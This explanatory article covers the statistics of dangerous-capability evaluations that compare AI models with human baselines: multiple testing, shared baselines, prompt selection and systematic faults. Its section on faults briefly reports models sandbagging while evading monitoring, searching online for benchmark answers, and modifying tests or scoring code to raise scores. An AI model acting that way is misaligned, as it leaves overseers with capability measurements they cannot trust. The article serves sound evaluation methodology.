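# Scattered exceedances of human baselines in dangerous capability evaluations: telling signal from noise

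## What does it mean for a model to beat a human baseline in some conditions?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Typical subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and some governments and outside laboratories run their own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argued that such tests are needed because a general-purpose model can turn out to be skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design even if its developer never aimed for those skills.

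Several developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. To judge how near a model is to a threshold, developers often compare it with skilled people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level on a key technical task, that is evidence that a barrier to harm remains. Such comparisons are easy to interpret when the model outperforms people in every condition or in none, but much harder when it does so in only a few.

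### How one evaluation becomes many conditions

A condition is a part of an evaluation that has its own score, such as one task, topic, language or tool setting. Evaluators create some of these divisions deliberately, because causing serious harm takes several steps and a model may be good at one and poor at another. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) divides a biology evaluation into three tasks: designing DNA fragments for assembly, disguising fragments so that they pass the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Each task has its own tools and up to ten variants of the prompt or the details, and eight models attempted each task ten times each. Each task also has its own group of human experts (12, 13 and 9 people), who scored an average of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. The models were weakest on the disguise task, for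 which no published protocol exists. Three of the eight refused every attempt at it, so they can't be compared with the experts on that task.

Other splits come from elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several wordings to check that a good score reflects knowledge and not a lucky phrasing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, lists other settings that can change a score in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). These include the randomness of the model's output, its reasoning effort, the company that serves it and whether its safeguards are on.

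Developers also test more than one version of a model. Anthropic evaluated two versions of Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns. A "helpful-only" version fell well short of running an operation by itself, and the fully trained version refused. Splitting results by topic and language adds more cells. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report on 22 models by the US standards agency NIST, found that the chemistry questions in one widely used science test were harder for the models than the physics or biology questions.

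These choices multiply quickly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of eight models crossed with five prompts, which makes 40 conditions. Testing every condition against every other would take 780 comparisons, and testing each one only against a human score would still take 40.

### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks the model is given. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses two private sets of science questions on which PhD-level experts scored 48% (chemistry) and 38% (biology). A model that scored 60% on both would lead by 12 points in chemistry and 22 in biology. Each set would count as an exceedance, a condition in which the model's measured score is above the human baseline.

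The meaning of a model's lead over a human baseline depends on who the people were and how they took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. The baseline score also has its own measurement error.

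Studies have found exceedances in some conditions but not others. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. Four of the study's eight sets of biology tasks had expert baselines, and novices with AI models beat the experts on three of those four.

### Measuring the noise

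A model's scores vary from one run to the next, and people's performance varies from day to day. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published difference between rival models.

The standard error measures this variation. It is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless testing would give. For pass/fail attempts, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts and people succeed in 21 of 50. The rates are 60% and 42%, each with a standard error of about 7 points. The measured lead is 18 points, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 10 points.

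The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they are not. On a reading test in which many questions share one passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Ten attempts at each of five questions are also much weaker evidence of skill beyond those five than single attempts at fifty questions. NIST formally distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions.

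A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test checks against the data, usually that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate in the condition is no higher than the people's. The test is one-sided because only a lead for the model counts as evidence against that hypothesis. The one-sided p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the measured one if the model and the people were equally good. For a lead of 18 percentage points with a standard error of 10, the p-value is 0.036, so two equal performers would produce such a lead about once in 28 tries. By convention, a result passes if its p-value is below 5%, which requires a lead of more than 1.645 standard errors, or 16.45 points here. A nominal exceedance is an exceedance that passes such a test with no correction for the number of tests.

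The p-value of 0.036 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Reading it as a 3.6% chance that the lead is a fluke is a mistake that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put near the top of a list of 25 misinterpretations. Training does not seem to prevent it. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings in every group.

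A 95% confidence interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many valid uses, 95% of intervals made this way contain the true difference. For the lead of 18, the interval runs from −1.6 to +37.6. It includes zero even though the same lead passed the one-sided test, because the interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the one-sided test puts its whole 5% at one end.

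### Twenty invented conditions

The running example from here on uses invented data. A developer has tested one model in twenty conditions, lettered in order of their results. In each condition, the model and people each made 50 independent attempts. Success rates are near one half, so the standard error of each difference is about 10 percentage points. With 50 pass/fail attempts per side, every difference would be an even number of percentage points, so the odd differences imply some partial credit. Miller points out that the pass/fail formula then slightly overstates the standard error.

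| Condition | Model minus human (points) | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value | Lead above 16.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +29 | +9.4 to +48.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| B | +21 | +1.4 to +40.6 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | +18 | −1.6 to +37.6 | 0.036 | Yes |
| D | +8 | −11.6 to +27.6 | 0.21 | No |
| E | +5 | −14.6 to +24.6 | 0.31 | No |
| F | +3 | −16.6 to +22.6 | 0.38 | No |
| G | 0 | −19.6 to +19.6 | 0.50 | No |
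| H | −2 | −21.6 to +17.6 | 0.58 | No |
| I | −4 | −23.6 to +15.6 | 0.66 | No |
| J | −5 | −24.6 to +14.6 | 0.69 | No |
| K | −6 | −25.6 to +13.6 | 0.73 | No |
| L | −8 | −27.6 to +11.6 | 0.79 | No |
| M | −9 | −28.6 to +10.6 | 0.82 | No |
| N | −11 | −30.6 to +8.6 | 0.86 | No |
| O | −12 | −31.6 to +7.6 | 0.88 | No |
| P | −14 | −33.6 to +5.6 | 0.92 | No |
| Q | −16 | −35.6 to +3.6 | 0.95 | No |
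| R | −18 | −37.6 to +1.6 | 0.96 | No |
| S | −21 | −40.6 to −1.4 | 0.98 | No |
| T | −24 | −43.6 to −4.4 | 0.99 | No |

The model leads in six conditions, ties in one and trails in thirteen, with an average difference of −3.3 points. Yet its leads in conditions A, B and C all pass an uncorrected one-sided 5% test. A developer could therefore accurately report either that the model is worse than people on average or that it is apparently better in three conditions. The average is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 2.2 points (10 divided by the square root of 20), so it is only one and a half standard errors below zero.

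### Three questions in one table

Someone looking at the top rows of the table is likely to run together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Is the lead in this condition real?
2. Does the model lead in any condition at all?
3. Would such a lead matter for harm?

A model's lead in one condition is real if the model would still be ahead after endless attempts by both sides. The p-value of 0.036 for condition C bears directly on this if the developer singled out C before seeing any results, but it can't be interpreted in the usual way if the developer noticed C because it stood out. According to Greenland and colleagues, one hidden assumption of every test is that nobody chose the result for presentation because its p-value was small.

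An evaluator can be confident that the model leads somewhere in the twenty rows while doubting each individual lead. If the evaluator had good grounds to give each of three leads an independent 80% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real would be over 99%, but the evaluator still could not say which. The average does not show whether the model leads anywhere, because a model can trail by 3 points overall and be far ahead in one condition, which may be what matters for risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests mean accuracy as a measure of typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* notes that reading overlapping error bars by eye does not show whether the best-scoring condition is really the best.

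A p-value doesn't measure how much harm a model could do. With 5,000 attempts per side instead of 50, the standard error would shrink to 1 point and a lead of 2 points would pass the test, even though a lead that small might make no practical difference. One remedy is to set a margin in advance, equal to the smallest lead over the baseline that would matter for risk. If the margin were 10 points, even condition A would fall just short, because its interval starts at 9.4.

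A large, real lead over a human baseline can also be harmless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The piece compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cautions that benchmark accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in the laboratory.

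A model can also do better in the laboratory than in simulation. When Liu and colleagues took their robot task into a real laboratory, scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, a better rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model had not always checked its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person kept returning error messages until the script compiled. Three attempts are very few, but they show that a test on a computer does not always overstate what a model can do.

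Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A lead over experts does not measure this. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices working with them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a user. A model that trails experts may also still help a novice a lot. Condition J, where the model is 5 points behind experts, could matter more than condition A if J tests a step where novices usually fail and A tests something they could have looked up.

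## How many exceedances would chance alone produce?

In the invented data, the model has nominal exceedances in conditions A, B and C. To judge whether three is a lot, an evaluator needs to know how many a model with no real lead would produce. Suppose the model and the people are exactly equal in all twenty conditions, and errors in different conditions are independent.

Each test then has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the expected number of exceedances is 20 × 0.05, or one. The probability of exactly k exceedances is C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k conditions out of twenty. This gives 36% for none, 38% for one and 19% for two. The model therefore has a 64% chance of at least one exceedance, and the most likely count is one, even though it is not truly better than the human baseline in any condition.

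The remaining 7.5% is the chance of three or more exceedances, so about one evaluation in thirteen would have at least as many as the table even if the model had no real lead. If anything, 7.5% is too high, because the model in the table trails by 3.3 points on average. If it truly trailed by 3.3 points in every condition, the chance of three or more exceedances would be about 1%.

The largest lead also tends to grow as the evaluator tests more conditions. If the model and the experts perform equally well, a single measured lead averages zero, but the largest of twenty averages 1.87 standard errors, or about 19 points here. The second largest averages about 14 points and the third about 11. With a hundred conditions, the largest would average about 25. A model reported to lead experts by 19 points in its best condition may therefore be no better than they are.

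Condition A's lead of 29 points is harder to explain by chance. The luckiest of twenty equal conditions would reach 29 points in about 4% of evaluations. The p-value of 0.002 is much lower because it applies to a single condition chosen in advance. The leads of 21 points in B and 18 points in C are about what the luckiest condition would show by chance alone.

### When all conditions share one human score

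So far each condition has had its own human attempts. But experts are expensive, so a developer who runs one task under twenty prompts or tool settings may compare all twenty results with the same set of human attempts. Any error in that human score then affects all twenty comparisons.

Medical researchers face the same problem when several treatments share a control group. *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials* (Howard, Brown and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for the resulting correlation between comparisons. If every condition has the same number of model attempts, the formula reduces to 1/(r + 1), where r is the number of human attempts divided by the number of model attempts per condition. With 50 human attempts and 50 model attempts per condition, the correlation is 0.5. Model attempts are usually much cheaper than human ones, so the correlation in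 an AI evaluation can be well above that. With 500 model attempts per condition and 50 human attempts in all, it would be 0.91.

A correlation of 0.5 changes the chance counts considerably, even though the model and the people are still equal everywhere:

| Exceedances among twenty equal conditions | Separate human scores | One shared human score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 64% | 34% |
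| Chance of three or more | 7.5% | 13% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The expected number stays at one because each test still has a 5% false positive rate, but the false positives now tend to occur together. The human score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the people score exactly at their true level, each condition has only a 1% chance of an exceedance. If they score 7 points too low, the chance in every condition is about 9%. At 14 points too low, it is about 37%, and the developer should expect seven exceedances from a model with no advantage.

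Howard and colleagues found the same pattern in trials that compare two treatments with one control group. Sharing the control group lowered the chance of at least one false positive from 9.75% to 9.1%, but raised the chance that both treatments would falsely appear superior from 0.06% to 0.46%. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, also note that further errors are more likely once one has occurred. In the twenty-condition example, an evaluator who sees at least one exceedance will see three or more 12% of the time with separate human scores and 38% of the time with a shared score.

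A cluster of exceedances is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An evaluator who finds five and treats them as independent will think chance would produce that many only about once in 400 evaluations, but when the conditions share a human score, it would happen about once in 15. More human attempts will solve this, but more model attempts or prompts won't, because the error lies in the human score. If the humans happen to score too high, the error can instead hide real leads in every condition at once, which is the more dangerous mistake.

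### Tests that never reach the report

The table has twenty rows, but the evaluators may have run many more than twenty tests to produce it. Evaluators often try several snapshots (versions of a model saved at different points in training), prompts and scaffolds (software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). They may also try different graders, cut-offs for a pass and ways of averaging the scores.

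Suppose that an evaluator tries five equally good prompts in each of the twenty conditions, with 50 fresh model attempts per prompt, and reports only the best result for each condition. If the model is no better than people, the chance of an exceedance in any one condition rises from 5% to about 17%, and the expected number of exceedances rises from one to 3.3. The chance of three or more is then about two in three. Three exceedances would therefore be unremarkable, but a reader who saw only the table couldn't know that. Statistical corrections for multiple tests don't solve this problem unless they count the unreported prompts.

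Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains why this problem is likely to be worse with AI models than with human subjects. An extra experiment on people costs money and takes weeks of recruitment, which limits how many variants a researcher can try. An extra run of a model may take seconds and cost pennies. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun too, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave researchers fewer choices. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The versions differed in the model family, the system prompt, the wording of the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present them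 as a robustness check.

That experiment studied behaviour rather than dangerous skills, and a test with a clear right answer leaves less room for interpretation. Still, many capability evaluations use custom-built tasks and prompts, where Vaccaro sees the most freedom.

Companies have selected model versions in this way on at least one public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 Arena points. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer may instead prefer a low score, because a high one could mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. Selecting the lowest of ten noisy scores understates the true score, on average, by as much as selecting the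 highest overstates it.

### Forking paths

Evaluators can run into this problem even if they do only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a researcher who looks at the data, makes sensible decisions about what to exclude and which comparison matters, and then runs a single test. With different data, the same researcher would have made different but equally sensible decisions and run a different test. The usual p-value doesn't account for those other tests, so it understates how easily chance could have produced some publishable result. Gelman and Loken regret the popular terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest a deliberate search. Researchers who know they didn't search this way may wrongly conclude that their p-values are valid.

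One of their examples is a study of whether physically stronger men are more likely to bargain in their own interest over the redistribution of wealth. The main result was not significant in the American sample when the researchers used the questions from their Danish study. It became significant after they removed two questions that seemed unreliable in the United States. The researchers had a reasonable case for removing them, but it depended on the data.

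Evaluators of AI models make similar decisions, such as whether a refusal counts as a failure or as missing data, whether a task is broken, and whether a nearly correct answer deserves credit. If an evaluator looked for bugs only in the tasks that the model failed, the score would drift upwards even if every repair were justified. Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity would matter much less with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. The running example, with 50 attempts per side and a standard error of 10 points, does not meet these conditions.

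It is also easy to find a plausible explanation for a pattern after seeing it. If a model beats experts only in condition B, someone will be able to say why B suits it. The ISIS-2 trial, a study of heart attack treatment with about 17,000 patients, became the classic warning about this because its researchers chose subgroups for which nobody could offer a sensible explanation. Overall, a month of daily aspirin clearly reduced vascular deaths, by 23%, with 804 among the 8,587 patients who took it and 1,016 among the 8,600 who did not. Peto (2011) recounts in *Current misconception 3* that the researchers then divided the patients by star sign and combined the least promising of the twelve groups. Aspirin appeared to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths among those who took it and 147 among those who did not, but it seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

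Doctors and regulators have acted on subgroup results that were not much better. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain). Only 179 of the 585 patients were women. US regulators approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

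The ISIS-2 result shows that picking the extremes from noisy results can produce a striking contrast where no real difference exists. It is no reason to assume that scattered exceedances in AI evaluations are noise, because a model's skill does differ between topics and tools, whereas nobody expects a star sign to change how aspirin works. Peto also warns that subgroup tests often miss real and important differences because they are so insensitive.

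### Reporting the best of many tries

Safety testers could object that their job is to find the model's best score, because a malicious user can try many prompts too, and a low score from a clumsy prompt is falsely reassuring. In guidelines published in 2024, ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, accordingly told evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and its tools. Another reason it gave for trying hard to get a high score is that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail an evaluation's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

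The objection is right about which prompt to look for, but the score that the search produces tends to be too high. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, with 50 attempts each. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the highest will be about 11 points too high on average. If the prompts differ in quality, the search will tend to find a better one, but its score will still include some luck.

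One response is to allow random guessing as many tries as the model had. On a test with two answers per question, random guessing gets 50% on average, and researchers usually treat anything above that as better than chance. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) replaces that figure with the expected best score of several random guessers, one for each prompt the researchers tried. If a single guesser has probability p of reaching some score, the best of t independent guessers reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. On 100 two-choice questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that average.

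Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks with six small language models. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those 255 (22%) fell short of the stronger chance level. They deliberately chose a hard setting, with weakened models and small sets of questions. When they reanalysed published results from better-performing models, only 3% to 10% of the above-chance results fell short of the stronger level. Calculating that level requires knowing how many prompts the researchers tried, which few papers report. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers on this kind of prompting and found three that reported the best score over several prompts, only one of which reported how many times it had used the test questions.

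A simpler solution is to choose the prompt on one set of data and measure the score on another. Under the ARC Evals guidelines, evaluators may improve their prompts and tools as much as they like on a development set of tasks, then measure the final score on a separate test set. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the evaluators may have fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks. ARC Evals called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet tested the full procedure, but later experiments support the use of separate sets.

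Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly split the tasks of 14 public benchmarks into random halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. On average, the top model's score was 2.4 points too high on the half used for ranking. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose the best prompt and scored it on the same questions, the results were 1 to 3 points above their reference value, partly because the reference averages over several prompts instead of taking the best one. They also chose a prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, which is a fairer comparison, and those scores were 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than when they used the same questions for both.

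These biases are small compared with the 11 points in the invented example, partly because most of the benchmarks have more than 50 questions and the competing models or prompts often succeed and fail on the same questions. The separate test set does not need to be large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines automated systems that repeatedly revise a model's instructions and keep the versions that score best. Testing on 64 separate questions estimated the gain more accurately than the system's own score on 64 questions it had used for selection, even when the system had only 16 questions to select on.

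The inflated score is a poor safety margin, even for a cautious developer who would rather err upwards, because the inflation has no connection with how dangerous the model is. It grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions, so the least thorough tests get the largest allowance. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the two largest corrections, of 3.9 and 3.1 points, were both on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. There is a good case for some allowance, because a fresh score measures only the prompt that the evaluators found, and someone else may later find a better one. The developer can add that allowance to the fresh score as a stated number of points.

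## How far can the human baseline be trusted?

The human score is an estimate, usually less certain than the model's. But evaluators often draw it as a plain horizontal line and put error bars only on the model's results. Liu and colleagues plotted their experts' average this way, although they gave its standard error in a table.

In the twenty invented conditions, an evaluator who treats the human score as exact will use only the standard error of the model's score, about 7.1 points, instead of the standard error of the difference between the two scores, 10 points. Condition C's lead of 18 points then looks like 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.8. This changes the result of a false discovery rate procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. With a limit of 10%, the procedure identifies only condition A as an exceedance when the evaluator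 uses the correct standard error, but identifies A, B and C when the evaluator uses 7.1 points.

The two extra exceedances appear only when the test ignores the error in the human score. Such a test, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%, would have an actual rate of 12%, so a model with no true lead on any evaluation would produce an average of 2.4 nominal exceedances instead of one. More model attempts could not reduce the standard error of the difference below 7.1 points, which is the standard error of the human score alone.

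Treating the human score as exact would be a much larger mistake in the results of Liu and colleagues. On the task of disguising DNA fragments, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 (standard error 0.01), and thirteen experts averaged 0.22 (standard error 0.07). The model's lead is 17 standard errors if the human score is treated as exact, but 2.4 when the uncertainty in both scores is included.

The 50 human attempts per condition in the invented data are also assumed to be independent, which in practice would mean 50 different people. Suppose instead that ten people made five attempts each. People differ in skill, so one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between two attempts by the same person is ρ, the squared standard error of the human score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and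 the standard error of the difference rises from 10 to 12.6 points. A lead must then exceed 20.8 points to pass the uncorrected test, so condition C fails and condition B only just passes.

### How evaluators build a baseline

To set a human baseline, evaluators have to decide whom to recruit, how much to pay them, how long to give them and which tools to allow. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) turned recommendations from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation into a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, and used it to review 115 existing ones. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably how models and people differ, though developers and researchers often claim "super-human" performance.

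*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work in support of several pieces of advice:

- Evaluators should choose the number of participants with a power calculation, which works out how many are needed to detect a lead of a given size.
- They should avoid biased recruitment, such as drawing all the experts from one research group.
- They should report comparable statistics for people and models, with a measure of uncertainty for both.

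Small baselines are so common because large ones are expensive, as a power calculation shows. Suppose the smallest lead worth finding in the invented evaluation is 10 points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it with an uncorrected test. Even with unlimited model attempts, this would take about 155 human attempts per condition, or 3,100 in all. At the $200 per task that Liu and colleagues paid their experts, the baseline would cost $620,000.

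People, like models, may perform below their best. Kimi K2.5, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 0.75 on designing DNA fragments, which put it at the 58th percentile of the twelve experts. Five experts therefore did about as well or better. Because the whole group averaged only 0.33, the other seven must have scored close to zero.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the task format lowered some participants' scores. All three tasks required participants to write code, whereas an expert would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Several submissions contained coding errors, even though every participant had at least two years of experience with the language. The researchers corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but not errors of logic. They also think feedback after the first task would have raised scores on the later ones. A model can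 therefore beat the participants' average of 0.33 without matching the experts who handled the format well.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. One of its makers told Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that a typical question describes a researcher who has grown a certain virus in a certain cell type, under stated conditions and for a stated time, and asks for the most likely cause of a problem.

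SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. The virologists it recruited had nearly six years of research experience on average. Other experts reviewed each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

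The virologists who provided the human baseline averaged 22.1% on subsets of questions matched to their declared areas of expertise. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that they had not written or reviewed the questions they were given. The article reports that 57 virologists helped develop the test, while SecureBio reports 68 question writers. Neither account gives the number of people who took the test for the baseline or the standard error of their average.

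That uncertainty matters most when a model is only slightly ahead. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, less than five points above the human baseline of 22.1%. It matters much less for recent models such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 58%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model treats the baseline as a fixed cut-off, but the model would still be ahead if the baseline were off by a few points.

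Subtracting the experts' average of 22.1% from a model's overall score also compares results on different sets of questions, because each expert answered only a subset matched to their expertise. SecureBio dealt with this by comparing OpenAI's o3 with each expert on only the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

The 22.1% average measures how often one expert, working alone, reaches the consensus answer of a few virologists on deliberately hard questions. It does not mean that virologists fail to solve nearly four-fifths of their laboratory problems. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the combined knowledge of many experts. In a real laboratory, though, a virologist who was stuck would ask colleagues. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to study how experts do on the test as a group (*SecureBio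 — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). A group would probably score higher, which would make the models' lead smaller.

An expert average also depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, so "above expert level" means little without the name of the test. AI Frontiers gives expert averages of 38% on BioLP-bench and 79% on ProtocolQA, two other tests of troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

### The RNA design task

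Anthropic's system card describes another biology baseline, from a task run with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology firm. Dyno has tested 57 people since 2018, all from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a score, but aren't told what the scores measure. They must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

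Anthropic set two benchmarks. A model passes the first if its average score over eight attempts is above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second if its average is above the best participant's score.

The 75th-percentile score and the best score are both uncertain benchmarks. With 57 people, the sample's 75th percentile could plausibly lie anywhere between the 64th and 86th percentiles of the wider group they came from. The best score also includes some luck. Even if all 57 people were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

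Critics also dispute whether the people and the model had comparable resources. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The time limits are similar, but critics estimate that the people had two to ten times more resources by cost. A million tokens cost about $50, while specialists in this field earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. If the critics are right, the test may understate what the model can do.

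Anthropic's results partly support this. Its recent models mostly scored higher in a separate version of the task with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight reports on earlier attempts. But the reports may explain much of the improvement. Anthropic doesn't compare these scores with the human ones, because the human participants didn't see any earlier attempts.

Equal time and equal cost are both defensible ways to compare skill. The amount a malicious user could afford is the more useful budget for judging danger, and many could afford far more than $50.

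### Faults that no correction removes

A larger sample reduces random error, and a correction for multiple tests accounts for the number of comparisons. Neither removes systematic error, which shifts scores in the same direction however many attempts the evaluator makes.

| Fault | Effect on the model's measured lead |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation of the model | Too small |
| Weak elicitation of the people | Too large |
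| Refusals counted as failures | Too small |
| Refusals left out of the score | Either |
| Covert underperformance by the model | Too small |
| Contaminated questions, whose answers the model has seen or can look up | Too large |
| Unintended solutions | Too large |
| Grader error | Either |

Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found that techniques such as training a model to use tools can raise its benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

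Refusals are hard to score. If an evaluator counts them as failures, a capable model can look incompetent. Liu and colleagues excluded them, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts at designing DNA fragments and got a perfect score on the rest. That result doesn't show whether it would have done as well on the ones it refused. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for several biology tests because refusals were lowering the scores. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can also reduce its performance.

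A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model sandbags without instructions, but it makes a low score with no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence of safety than before.

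Contaminated questions and unintended solutions can instead inflate model scores. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models searching the internet for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. METR saw models modify the tests or the scoring code to get higher scores. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more, so the problem may be growing.

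Grader errors can raise or lower a model's score. Anthropic tests whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening, and warns that its automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. On the VCT, SecureBio found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If the models are right in those cases, the test understates their ability.

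Many of these faults affect several conditions at once, because the conditions share a grader, an interface, a set of tools or a version of the model. Suppose the model has no true lead in any of the twenty invented conditions, but an awkward interface lowers every human score by 10 points. The chance of a nominal exceedance in each condition rises from 5% to 26%, and the expected number rises from one to about five. If weak elicitation instead lowers every model score by 10 points, the chance of detecting a true lead of 20 points in a given condition falls from 64% to 26%.

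More data can make a biased human baseline more misleading. With 5,000 attempts per side and a standard error of 1 point, an interface that lowered human scores by 10 points would produce an exceedance in practically all twenty conditions. All of them would pass a false discovery rate procedure because their p-values would be tiny. The p-values would correctly indicate that the gap was not due to chance, but the interface would have caused it.

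A fault can also affect only a few conditions. If A, B and C were the only conditions with web access, the model might exceed the human baseline in them because it found the answers online. Repeating the test would reproduce the same three exceedances, so the evaluator would need to change the suspected cause, for example by blocking the sites that host the answers, and see whether the exceedances disappeared.

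### Novices, average experts and top experts

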